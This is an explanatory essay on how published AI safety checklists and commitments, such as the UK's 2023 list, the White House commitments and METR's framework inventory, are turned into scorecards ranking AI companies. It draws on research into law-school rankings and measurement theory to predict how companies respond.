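# How AI safety checklists become competitive scorecards, and what that does to AI companies

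## Safety checklists, scorecards and the people who use them

An AI safety checklist is a published list of practices for companies that build artificial intelligence, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or giving staff a protected way to report problems. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have written such lists since 2023, mostly to set minimum expectations or to describe what companies already do. Other people then use the lists to compare companies, counting how many of the practices each one follows and publishing the result as a percentage. Newspapers report who came first and last, and a customer or investor may look at the results before choosing between companies. Whether these comparisons change what the companies do is an open question, and it matters in practice because publishing a grade costs far less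 than inspecting a company or taking it to court.

### Floors, inventories, scorecards and rankings

Britain's MOT, a yearly roadworthiness test that most cars more than three years old must pass, uses a checklist. An examiner checks points such as brakes, lights and tyres, and the car either satisfies each one or does not. The MOT is also a floor, meaning a minimum that everyone has to meet, with no credit for exceeding it. A car with much better brakes than the test requires gets the same certificate as any other car that passes.

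Euro NCAP, a European organisation, crash-tests new car models and awards each one up to five stars. Carmakers print the stars in their advertising, and buyers who would never read a crash report can use them to compare cars quickly. A scorecard is a published set of points, percentages or grades for named products or companies, and each scored item on it is an indicator. A ranking lists those products or companies from best to worst. The scorer may supply the order, or readers can easily work it out from the scores.

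An inventory has no scores. A motoring magazine's table of which airbags come with each car model is an inventory, and it leaves open whether seven airbags are better than six.

These forms can turn into one another. British motoring publications have used the MOT results that the government releases to list the models that fail most often. The test has not changed and was not designed to compare models, but people now use this floor as a league table. It is a poor one in some respects, because a model can come out badly when its owners drive long distances or skip servicing. In the discussion of AI safety lists below, "conversion" means this kind of change, in which people start to use a floor, checklist or inventory as a scorecard or ranking.

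### The main documents, 2023 to 2025

Most of the scoring draws on a handful of texts. They concern "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

- July 2023: seven American companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them, agreed a set of voluntary commitments with the White House, including a promise to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.
- September 2023: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. It applies to Anthropic alone, and Anthropic can rewrite it.
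- October 2023: the British government published a list of emerging safety processes for frontier AI companies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the list as a point of reference and not as policy that anyone must enact. Ministers had separately asked companies to publish their own safety policies, and six did so on the same day.
- May 2024: sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, and each promised to publish a safety framework.
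- July 2025: the European Commission received the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Most of the paperwork goes to the regulator and not to the public.
- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which binds the largest developers and obliges them to publish their frameworks.

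Over these two years governments moved from requests to requirements, but the requirements stayed close to what some companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that the more demanding bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. One would expect a minimum standard to develop this way, but it also means that a company could score well on some of these lists by writing down what it already does.

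### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Under such a framework, a company names a dangerous ability a model could have and describes a threshold for it. The company then tests its models, usually before release and at intervals during training, to see whether any is close to the threshold. If one is, the company tightens security to prevent theft of the model and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds back the release or stops development.

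Anthropic's framework, for example, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Both definitions leave room for judgement, such as how much help is "significant", and Anthropic makes most of those judgements itself.

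Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides the frameworks into nine elements and records which companies include each. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protection against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when testing takes place. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing that tries to draw out a model's full capabilities, so that the results do not understate the danger.

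METR's table is an inventory. It has no points and no order of merit. Yet a reader with a pencil can convert it in a few minutes by adding up the elements for each company:

| Company | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, NVIDIA | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

The scores, 44 percent for Cohere and full marks for six companies, count the topics each company's document covers and do not measure safety. METR's definition of the accountability element, for example, refers to *intentions* to set up oversight, so a company can earn that point before any overseer exists. METR also notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere's low total may therefore reflect either a different idea of what the document is for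 or less care about severe risk, and a reader cannot tell which from the total.

METR published no such totals, but it did not discourage comparison. In its separate index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR warns that a listing is not an endorsement and says it hopes access to the texts will lead to more "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, many companies promised to write safety frameworks, which only a few had tried before. The text of their commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings: managing risk, being accountable, and being transparent. Signatories agreed to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case,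 they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". To show that they had met these commitments, they would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the White House commitments almost item for item.

Signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when an exception applies, so when someone later scores companies against the text, a missing document could be a broken promise or a permitted omission. The text also contains no penalties. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but METR's March 2025 index lists six signatories that had missed the deadline and still had no framework, including the French company Mistral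 AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### Where the EU Code and SB 53 stand in law

The EU Code is voluntary but supports a binding law, the AI Act, which leads to some confusion about whether the Code "binds". Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than a thousand interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 for newer models, and will be able to from August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is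 higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

Signing the Code simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, but a provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. A provider that does not sign must comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission's AI Office has started checking, and on 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, interprets these requests as the end of a cooperative period in which companies could still prepare.

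Under the Code, signatories whose models may pose systemic risks give the AI Office their framework and a report on each such model, but publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Outsiders who score companies from public documents will therefore miss much of what the regulator sees.

SB 53, by contrast, centres on publication. Since 1 January 2026, it has required each "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the term means a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Developers must also publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents to the state, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that violations carry civil penalties. New York and Illinois have since passed similar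 laws. The main threat to all three laws is federal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft bill that would restrict state law on the subject for three years.

Commentators disagree about how firmly SB 53 holds companies to account. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful, and describes a design in which companies choose and disclose their own practices while public bodies check their claims. The checking is currently the weaker part of that design, and *Trust but Verify*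 also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

SB 53 sets an unusual minimum standard, because every large developer must publish a framework and keep to it, but each decides how much its framework promises. A cautious lawyer might advise promising little, since a company cannot breach a commitment it never made. A scorecard that gives points for detailed commitments encourages the opposite. The freedom to choose also makes companies hard to compare, because two can both comply while holding themselves to quite different standards. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes this complaint about Europe, where providers still partly decide by their own criteria what counts as safe and when they have tested enough.

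### Converted lists and purpose-built indexes

AI safety scores originate in different ways, though commentators tend to treat them as one phenomenon. Some are based on documents that weren't written as scorecards. The British government wrote its list of processes as a point of reference, and researchers later scored companies against it, as others did with the White House commitments. Other scores come from indexes designed from the start to compare companies, such as the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades.

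The difference between a converted checklist and a purpose-built index affects how far one should trust the scores. A reference list has no need for items of equal weight. It may put a broad duty on one line and spread a narrow one over six, which distorts the score if someone later counts lines. Index designers at least have to decide what each indicator is worth, and a critic can argue with the decision. Only a converted list is evidence that checklists turn into scorecards, because a purpose-built index was a scorecard from the start, although it can still be evidence about how companies respond to grades. The distinction is less clear where an index borrows its indicators from the government lists.

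### Two effects to look for, and why they are hard to see

Scores could change what companies disclose and how much money, staff or computing power they invest in safety. These two effects need separate evidence. A company that loses points for having no public whistleblowing policy can post one within a week, and it may be a policy its staff have had for years. Better protection against theft takes specialists and a budget, and outsiders may never see it. Scores may well change disclosure a good deal and investment very little.

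Both questions are hard to answer because there are so few companies. With twelve published frameworks and twenty Seoul signatories, one change of leadership or one lawsuit can shift an average. There is also no natural comparison group, because scorers concentrate on the leading companies and those they leave out are mostly smaller or less advanced.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of scorecards from other reasons for publishing a framework. A company that published its first framework in February 2025 had a Seoul deadline that month and European rules coming in August, and the first AI Safety Index had appeared only two months before. Its managers may also have simply thought a framework was a good idea. The problem has been worse since January 2026, because California law now requires large developers to publish frameworks regardless of how scorers rate them.

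Safety spending is even harder to trace, because companies publish little about it. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their commitments. The Code is more specific about the kinds of resource. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Code sets an amount or requires companies to publish one. A published figure would also need careful interpretation. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests is also making a product that cautious customers will buy, so the company can record the salary as either safety or product spending.

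## What theories of measurement predict when organizations are ranked

Scholars were studying what rankings do to organisations long before anyone graded AI companies, and American law schools are among their best-documented cases. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked the schools since 1990. Its editors wanted to help applicants choose, and *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) quotes their complaint that shoppers could compare compact-disc players more easily than professional schools. They did not set out to reform legal education, but law schools reorganised themselves around the ranking. AI companies might do the same with scores drawn from government lists, which were also written for another purpose.

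### How law schools reacted

People often behave differently when they know they are being measured. Social scientists call this reactivity, and experimenters usually try to eliminate it because it distorts their results. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, instead studies reactivity itself, drawing on 136 interviews with law school staff, visits to schools, and admissions data. Interviews can show how deans take a ranking into account when making decisions, but they are less useful for establishing how often the ranking changes the outcome. A dean may also use the ranking as an excuse for an unpopular choice.

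Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms behind the reactions. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, an expectation that comes true because people act on it. An administrator whose school had dropped from the second tier to the third, perhaps by little more than chance, spoke of "a vicious cycle" in which students and employers asked why they should bother with a third-tier school. The school then got weaker students, and weaker students lower a school's next ranking.

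The other mechanism is commensuration, the expression of different qualities on one common scale for comparison. U.S. News combined reputation (40 percent), admissions selectivity (25 percent), graduates' employment (20 percent) and resources (15 percent) into a single score, with the top school set at 100. An applicant could then compare any two schools at a glance, however different they were, but that comparison left out any quality not in the formula. In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed a letter warning applicants that the ranking omitted the quality of teaching, among other things.

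A measure's official weight in a ranking formula can also understate its effect on rank. The typical entrance test score of a school's new students made up only 12.5 percent of the total, but Klein and Hamilton, whose 1998 analysis Sauder and Lancaster cite, found that it could account for 90 percent of the differences in rank. A dean who wanted to raise a school's rank could see that test scores were the measure to improve.

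Espeland and Sauder sort the schools' responses into three kinds, and Sauder and Lancaster give examples of each:

- Redistribution of resources. Schools moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high test scores, and paid for glossy brochures to send to the people who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.
- Redefinition of work. Career offices that used to advise students turned their attention to getting the employment figures as high as possible.
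- Gaming, or raising a score without improving the quality that it is meant to measure. Some schools gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed. Others encouraged weak candidates to apply, because rejecting them made the school look selective.

One of the few deans who supported the rankings recalled that deans could once boast freely about their programmes, and added, "With these numbers, you can't just talk." Someone comparing AI companies could make the same argument, since a company that calls itself careful may have to produce a document once a scorer asks for one.

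### What a place in the ranking was worth

Sauder and Lancaster measured the response to rankings using data from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself from year to year, so lasting differences between schools, such as fame or location, could not explain the results. Among the top 50 schools, a rise of one place was associated with nearly 19 more applications. The share of applicants with very high test scores rose by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 points. The share of applicants who were accepted fell by 0.2 points.

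The effects of moving one place are small, but schools often moved further. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications dropped by nearly 20 percent the next year, compared with an average drop of 9 percent for top-tier schools. Schools near the middle had almost identical scores, so a small difference in score could move a school many places. In a typical year, about two-thirds of the top 50 changed rank.

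Below the top 50, the magazine sorted schools into three broad tiers and listed each tier alphabetically. Which of these tiers a school was in had no significant effect on the number of applications it received, although second-tier schools attracted more high scorers than fourth-tier ones. People may therefore react more to exact ranks than to broad bands, though the top 50 also differ from other schools in ways that could explain the difference in response.

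The evidence for a spiral is weaker than the interviews suggest. In Sauder and Lancaster's model, one extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants predicts a later gain of about half a place. A rise of one place brings only 0.13 percentage points more of these applicants, which predicts a further rise of about 0.06 of a place. Donors and trustees could add to the effect, but the model doesn't include them. A spiral could also arise through the reputation survey if last year's ranking influences respondents. Schmalbeck tested this in 2001 and found that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year.

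Later work also questions how much applicants care about rankings. In *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, Frye and Ryan asked whether a school that rose in the ranking enrolled a stronger class the next year. According to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants*, they compared a decade of rankings with the choices of students with the best grades and test scores. The rankings and the students' choices were at best very weakly related, and Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore the rankings.

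That conclusion goes a little too far. A school that has just dropped in the rankings may spend more on scholarships to keep its class strong, so the class would look unaffected even though the drop had cost the school money. Frye and Ryan also studied enrolled classes, whereas Sauder and Lancaster's clearest result concerns applications. Still, the newer findings are a good reason not to assume that the effects found for 1996 to 2003 hold in other periods.

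People also weigh rank against other things they want. Henderson and Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, found that students would pay extra for an elite school, but that those choosing among the rest would often give up a higher-ranked school for lower tuition. A ranking can also matter much less to one audience than to another. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* found no evidence that changes in rank affected graduates' salaries or their chances of a job, so employers may not react at all.

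### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is one of two well-known laws that describe what can go wrong when people act on a measure. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Suppose that careful AI companies happen to publish longer safety policies, and a scorer notices and starts awarding points for length. Careless companies then write longer policies too, and people can no longer use length to identify the careful ones.

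Campbell's law, which comes from research on social programmes, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Jerome Skolnick's research on American police in the 1960s gives examples of both. Officers under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes sometimes delayed recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted the statistic. They also distorted justice by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some the burglars had not committed.

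If only Goodhart's law applies, an AI scorecard gradually stops distinguishing good companies from bad ones, but no company becomes less safe. Campbell's law implies that safety work itself may suffer. Neither law predicts how large the damage will be or when it will occur, and "will tend to" allows exceptions.

### Several tasks, only some of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Such pay could make teachers work harder, but it could also lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

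Their model has a simple version with two tasks, in which the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all. The best rate of bonus for the measured task is then:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The worker gives up k units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write k as C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio that describes how the worker's costs change.) The employer should therefore pay the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

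Suppose, for illustration, that B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other kind, so k = 0.5. The best bonus is then 1. If each unit displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, and a positive bonus does more harm than good. The two tasks can also help each other, which makes k negative. For example, a teacher who drills basic grammar may find it easier to teach essay writing afterwards. At k = −0.5, the best bonus rises to 5.

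Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat wage is sometimes best even when a good measure is available. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on speed comes directly out of time spent on care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. This result also assumes that the builder will take some care without extra pay.

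A scorecard can drive out unscored safety work only if an AI company has some other reason to do that work. Its staff may believe in it, or the company may fear an accident that would ruin it. A company with neither reason would not do the work even without a scorecard. Unlike an employer, who sets a worker's pay, a scorer has no control over a company's income and can only offer praise or embarrassment.

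In the model, workers who own their equipment have a reason to look after it, so an employer can safely give them stronger incentives to produce. An AI company similarly owns its reputation for reliable products and has a reason to protect it whatever the scorers do. It has less reason to guard against harms that would fall mainly on other people, so gaps in a scorecard are more dangerous when they involve those harms.

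### An illustration with ten units of effort

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 10 units of effort to spend on safety. Each unit earns 1 point if spent on something visible, such as publishing a policy, and nothing if spent on work that outsiders never see, such as searching for faults in the company's own safeguards.

When the company only has to reach a pass mark of 4, it spends 4 units on visible items and has up to 6 left for unobserved work. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a ranking in which a rival has 7 points. To beat the rival, the company needs 8 points, which doubles its published score but cuts the most it can spend on unobserved work by two-thirds, to 2 units.

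Whether the public is safer depends on what each kind of work achieves. Throughout the table, the company uses its whole budget and each unit of unobserved work provides 1 unit of protection. The other assumptions vary.

| Protection from each visible item | Budget under the ranking | Total protection, pass mark of 4 | Total protection, 8 points to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
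| 1.5 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When a company's budget is fixed, whether a ranking helps or harms safety depends on whether the visible items protect more than the work they replace. Competition is much less likely to do harm when the scorer rewards good protections, such as a tested defence against theft, than when the scorer rewards paperwork.

Rivalry can also increase the total effort spent on safety. If managers hate coming second and add 2 units of effort, safety is as good as it would be without the ranking, even though the scored items are only half as useful as the unscored ones. If they add 4, safety improves. But the extra effort has to come from outside safety. Moving engineers from an unscored safety team to a scored one doesn't increase the total.

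The table overstates the benefit of a floor, because a floor doesn't require the company to spend its remaining 6 units on safety. A company that stops at the pass mark and spends the rest on its next product gets only 2 units of protection from four half-useful items. A ranking would push it to complete eight items, for 4 units of protection. Rankings therefore do the most good among companies that would otherwise do the minimum, and the most harm among those already doing valuable work that nobody sees. Scorers will often find it hard to tell these companies apart.

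The rival can respond too, and if it has the same budget and goes to 9 points, the company needs all 10 to win and has nothing left for unobserved work. A maximum score stops this race but allows ties at the top. For instance, the six companies that already cover everything in METR's inventory could not raise their totals by adding another topic.

### Where the comparison with law schools is weak

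When Sauder and Lancaster collected their data, the magazine ranked more than 180 accredited law schools every year. Only twelve AI companies have published frameworks, which is too few to estimate reliably the effect of moving one place in a ranking. The small number may also change how companies behave, because the head of an AI company knows which two or three rivals to watch, while a law dean competes with many schools. Rivalry could be fiercer as a result, or the companies could quietly settle on similar practices.

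Law schools faced one dominant ranker, whereas several organisations score AI companies. An AI company that does badly on one scorecard can point to another, and it gains less than a law school did from fitting its documents to a single set of criteria. But if the scorers borrow their items from the same government lists, companies face nearly the same criteria on every scorecard.

The largest difference is the audience. Law schools need a new class every year, and U.S. News published its ranking in March, just before most students chose in April. A business that buys AI has no such calendar. It may care more about price or what the model can do, and it may already depend on one supplier. If customers do not act on the scores, the self-fulfilling prophecy loses its main cause, although embarrassment in the press or among a company's own staff could still produce reactivity. Ratings of hospitals,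 restaurants and polluters have other audiences and may be closer comparisons in some respects.

AI companies could also react faster than law schools in some ways, since posting a policy takes much less time than attracting students with better test scores.

### Predictions for AI companies

The theories lead to four predictions that researchers can check against company records:

- Companies will disclose more about scored items than about similar unscored ones. The best test compares the two within the same company, before and after the scorer publishes its criteria. A rise in both would suggest another cause, such as a new law or a general move towards openness.
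- Companies will cluster away from the bottom. Coming last is embarrassing, and a company with few points can usually find some cheap ones. Researchers should expect part of this change without any reactivity, because a company that scores badly partly by bad luck will tend to do better next time. They would need to see low scorers improve more on scored items than on unscored ones.
- Companies will fit their wording to the rubric, the written criteria that a scorer uses to award points. New versions of a policy would adopt the scorer's headings and phrases, perhaps without any change in what the company promises to do. Dates matter here, because scorers also copy language from companies and both copy it from governments.
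- Companies will put less effort into safety work that nobody scores. Researchers cannot infer this from a company's silence. They would need spending or staffing figures from before and after the scoring began, or a regulator's inspection records. The other three predictions could all come true while safety work stayed the same or even grew, so this is the one that would reveal whether scorecards do harm.

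## Documents that trace checklists being turned into scores

Readers can trace how a checklist became a scorecard by comparing the original text with the scored version and noting what the scorer added. Turning a checklist into a scorecard takes five steps, most of which require choices that the checklist's writers never had to make.

1. Split the text into items. A sentence that contains four promises can become one item or four.
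2. Assign points. The scorer decides what earns a point, and what happens when there is no evidence either way.
3. Weight the items. Counting them all equally is also a choice of weights.
4. Add up the points for each company.
5. Publish the totals, usually with the best company first.

### The British list of October 2023

The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) five days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The document covers nine processes, such as testing models, securing them against theft and checking training data, and breaks each into several practices. The government described the list as "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that the order of the processes did not reflect their importance. Some of the practices were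 still only under discussion among academics and campaigners. The government warned that a few might prove infeasible or undesirable, and it left companies to judge which applied to them.

Fifteen researchers, some of them from Cambridge and Oxford, then used the list to grade the safety policies that six companies had just published. Their paper, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), counted 42 practices. A company got two points for each practice it met, one if it "maybe" met it, and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. The reviewers converted the total to a percentage and then to a letter grade, from A for 90 percent or more down to F for less than 50 percent.

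| Company | Published score | Points out of 84 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F |

The point totals here are the only whole numbers that round to the published percentages. By these totals, Google DeepMind and Microsoft finished one point ahead of OpenAI, the difference between "maybe meets" and "meets" on one of 42 practices. At least two people checked each score, but they were judging how well a company's text matched the government's, and a second team could easily have changed a one-point gap. The letter grades are sensible for these three companies, which all get a C, but elsewhere they exaggerate small differences. Meta was two points short of an E, and Anthropic would have dropped to a C if it had lost two points.

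The government had offered a menu of practices for companies to choose from, but the reviewers also changed the wording, calling them "best practice" that companies "should be following", so a company that followed only some of them fell short. Meta is the clearest case. It lost most of its points on securing its models against theft and monitoring misuse, and it had publicly argued for releasing models openly for anyone to download. Under the government's wording, Meta could have said that some of these practices did not apply to it, but the reviewers took off points for them. Meta may still have deserved to lose those points, because the government itself wrote that developers who release models openly give up many ways of preventing misuse.

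Nobody chose the weights, but they affected the companies' scores. The government's text lists seven practices under "responsible capability scaling", its name for the kind of policy now called a frontier safety framework. If each of these was one of the 42 practices, the subject was worth a sixth of all the points, compared with a ninth if the nine processes had been weighted equally. Only Anthropic had published such a policy by then. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all lost points mainly in this section, so Anthropic's lead was partly due to how many practices the government listed there.

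Some points depended on how companies had answered the government's request. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. Amazon's reply was short. Both companies may have had better practices than their scores suggest.

There is good evidence that the UK Government meant its list to be used to compare companies. It wanted readers to "understand, interpret and compare" their policies, and it offered the document as a guide to "what good policy might look like". The researchers added the points, the equal weights, the letter grades and the idea of falling short. They did so openly, hoping to encourage a "race to the top", and published their spreadsheet so that readcould change the scores and see how the totals moved. They also criticised the list. All six companies met the practice of conducting research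 to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had worded it too vaguely. Vague wording matters less in a list of options than on a scorecard, where this item gave every company two easy points.

### The White House commitments

Scoring the companies that signed the White House commitments seems fairer than scoring companies against a menu of options, because the signatories had at least promised something. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The signatories were the first seven companies, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

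The White House text is three pages long and contains eight commitments. Wang and colleagues split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage quoted word for word from the commitments. They still had to make up part of the standard themselves. In one sentence of the seventh commitment, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage the risks of AI proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the first four promises into four indicators and left out the fifth. The sentence doesn't define what it means to empower a team, so the scorers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, passed.

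The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent there, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the other 117, about seven for each company, by discussion. Publishing these figures helps readers judge how large a gap between two companies needs to be before it means much. In the results section, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 83.3 percent, or 25 points, but Anthropic's score sheet contains 24 passes, which is 80 percent. The gap is at most one point, so it is reasonable to treat the two as roughly equal.

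Whether they stay roughly equal depends on the weights. The eight commitments produced between two and seven indicators each, so counting every indicator equally gives public reporting, with seven, more than twice the weight of protecting model weights, with three. A scorer could just as reasonably have averaged within each commitment first and then given all eight the same weight. The published scores for three companies come out as follows under the two methods:

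| Company | Each indicator counts equally | Each commitment counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% |

Under the second method, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic grows from three percentage points to eight, although no company has done anything different. The lead grows because this method gives less weight to public reporting, where Anthropic passed all seven indicators, and more to using AI to address society's greatest challenges, where it passed none of the three.

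### Missing evidence and missing products

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent protection against theft could keep its word to the White House and still score zero if it told nobody about that protection.

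Wang and colleagues knew this and defended their rule. The companies had publicized their promises and spoken in favour of transparency, so the researchers thought it appropriate to judge them on what they disclosed. They also considered the rule fair between companies, because each one controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They accepted that a company may have security reasons for not describing its protections, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has told a government. But for each indicator on protecting model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so they inferred that the others could also say more without helping thieves.

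The argument is strongest for public reporting, because companies had promised to publish. It also works for bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults), because a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. It is weaker for security, where it supports only the conclusion that most companies could disclose more than they do. We can't tell from it how many of the eleven companies that scored zero have poor security. Yet the paper's title is about whether companies "make good" on their commitments, and a reader who sees only the 17 percent may easily conclude that they do not.

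By contrast, companies with no relevant product got full marks by default for watermarking, which means labelling AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Anthropic made no models that produce either, so it received all four points. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 percent. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them by default. The seven companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, so the high marks were partly earned.

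The researchers also gave a company credit for a good step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A company's score can therefore make its practices look better or worse than they are.

The study's scoring rules partly explain one of its main findings, that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent while the other ten companies averaged 39. The scorers treated membership as evidence for two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two indicators are worth nearly 7 percentage points, so they account for at most a fifth of the gap. The rest must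 have other causes, perhaps the members' larger budgets or a closer fit between the commitments and their business.

Wang and colleagues cared more about improving companies' commitments than about ranking the companies. They recommended that governments word commitments precisely, fit them to what each company does, and require companies to report on what they have done. They also cite similar studies. The first they know of, from 2023, scored AI companies against the European Parliament's proposed text of the AI Act, which was not yet law. Another used a voluntary risk-management framework from an American standards agency. It seems researchers will score companies against a draft law, a promise or a piece of guidance if it can be split into items.

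### What a count of METR's inventory hides

METR took the first step in turning a checklist into scores but left readers to add up each company's elements. The totals produce a ranking in which six companies tie for first with all nine elements and Cohere comes last with four.

In August 2024, METR published the first version of its inventory of AI safety frameworks, which described the elements shared by those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the inventory is used as a scorecard, those three companies start with full marks because the criteria came from their own frameworks, and every company added since earns points for resembling them. Recording common practice is reasonable in an inventory, but a scorecard built this way gives no credit for a good idea that the first three companies did not have.

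How METR split the text would also affect a company's score. METR lists conditions for halting a model's release separately from conditions for halting its development, and Amazon has only the first. A scorer who combined the two and gave credit for either would put Amazon level with the leaders. Another scorer might drop the three elements that all twelve frameworks contain, since they don't help rank the companies.

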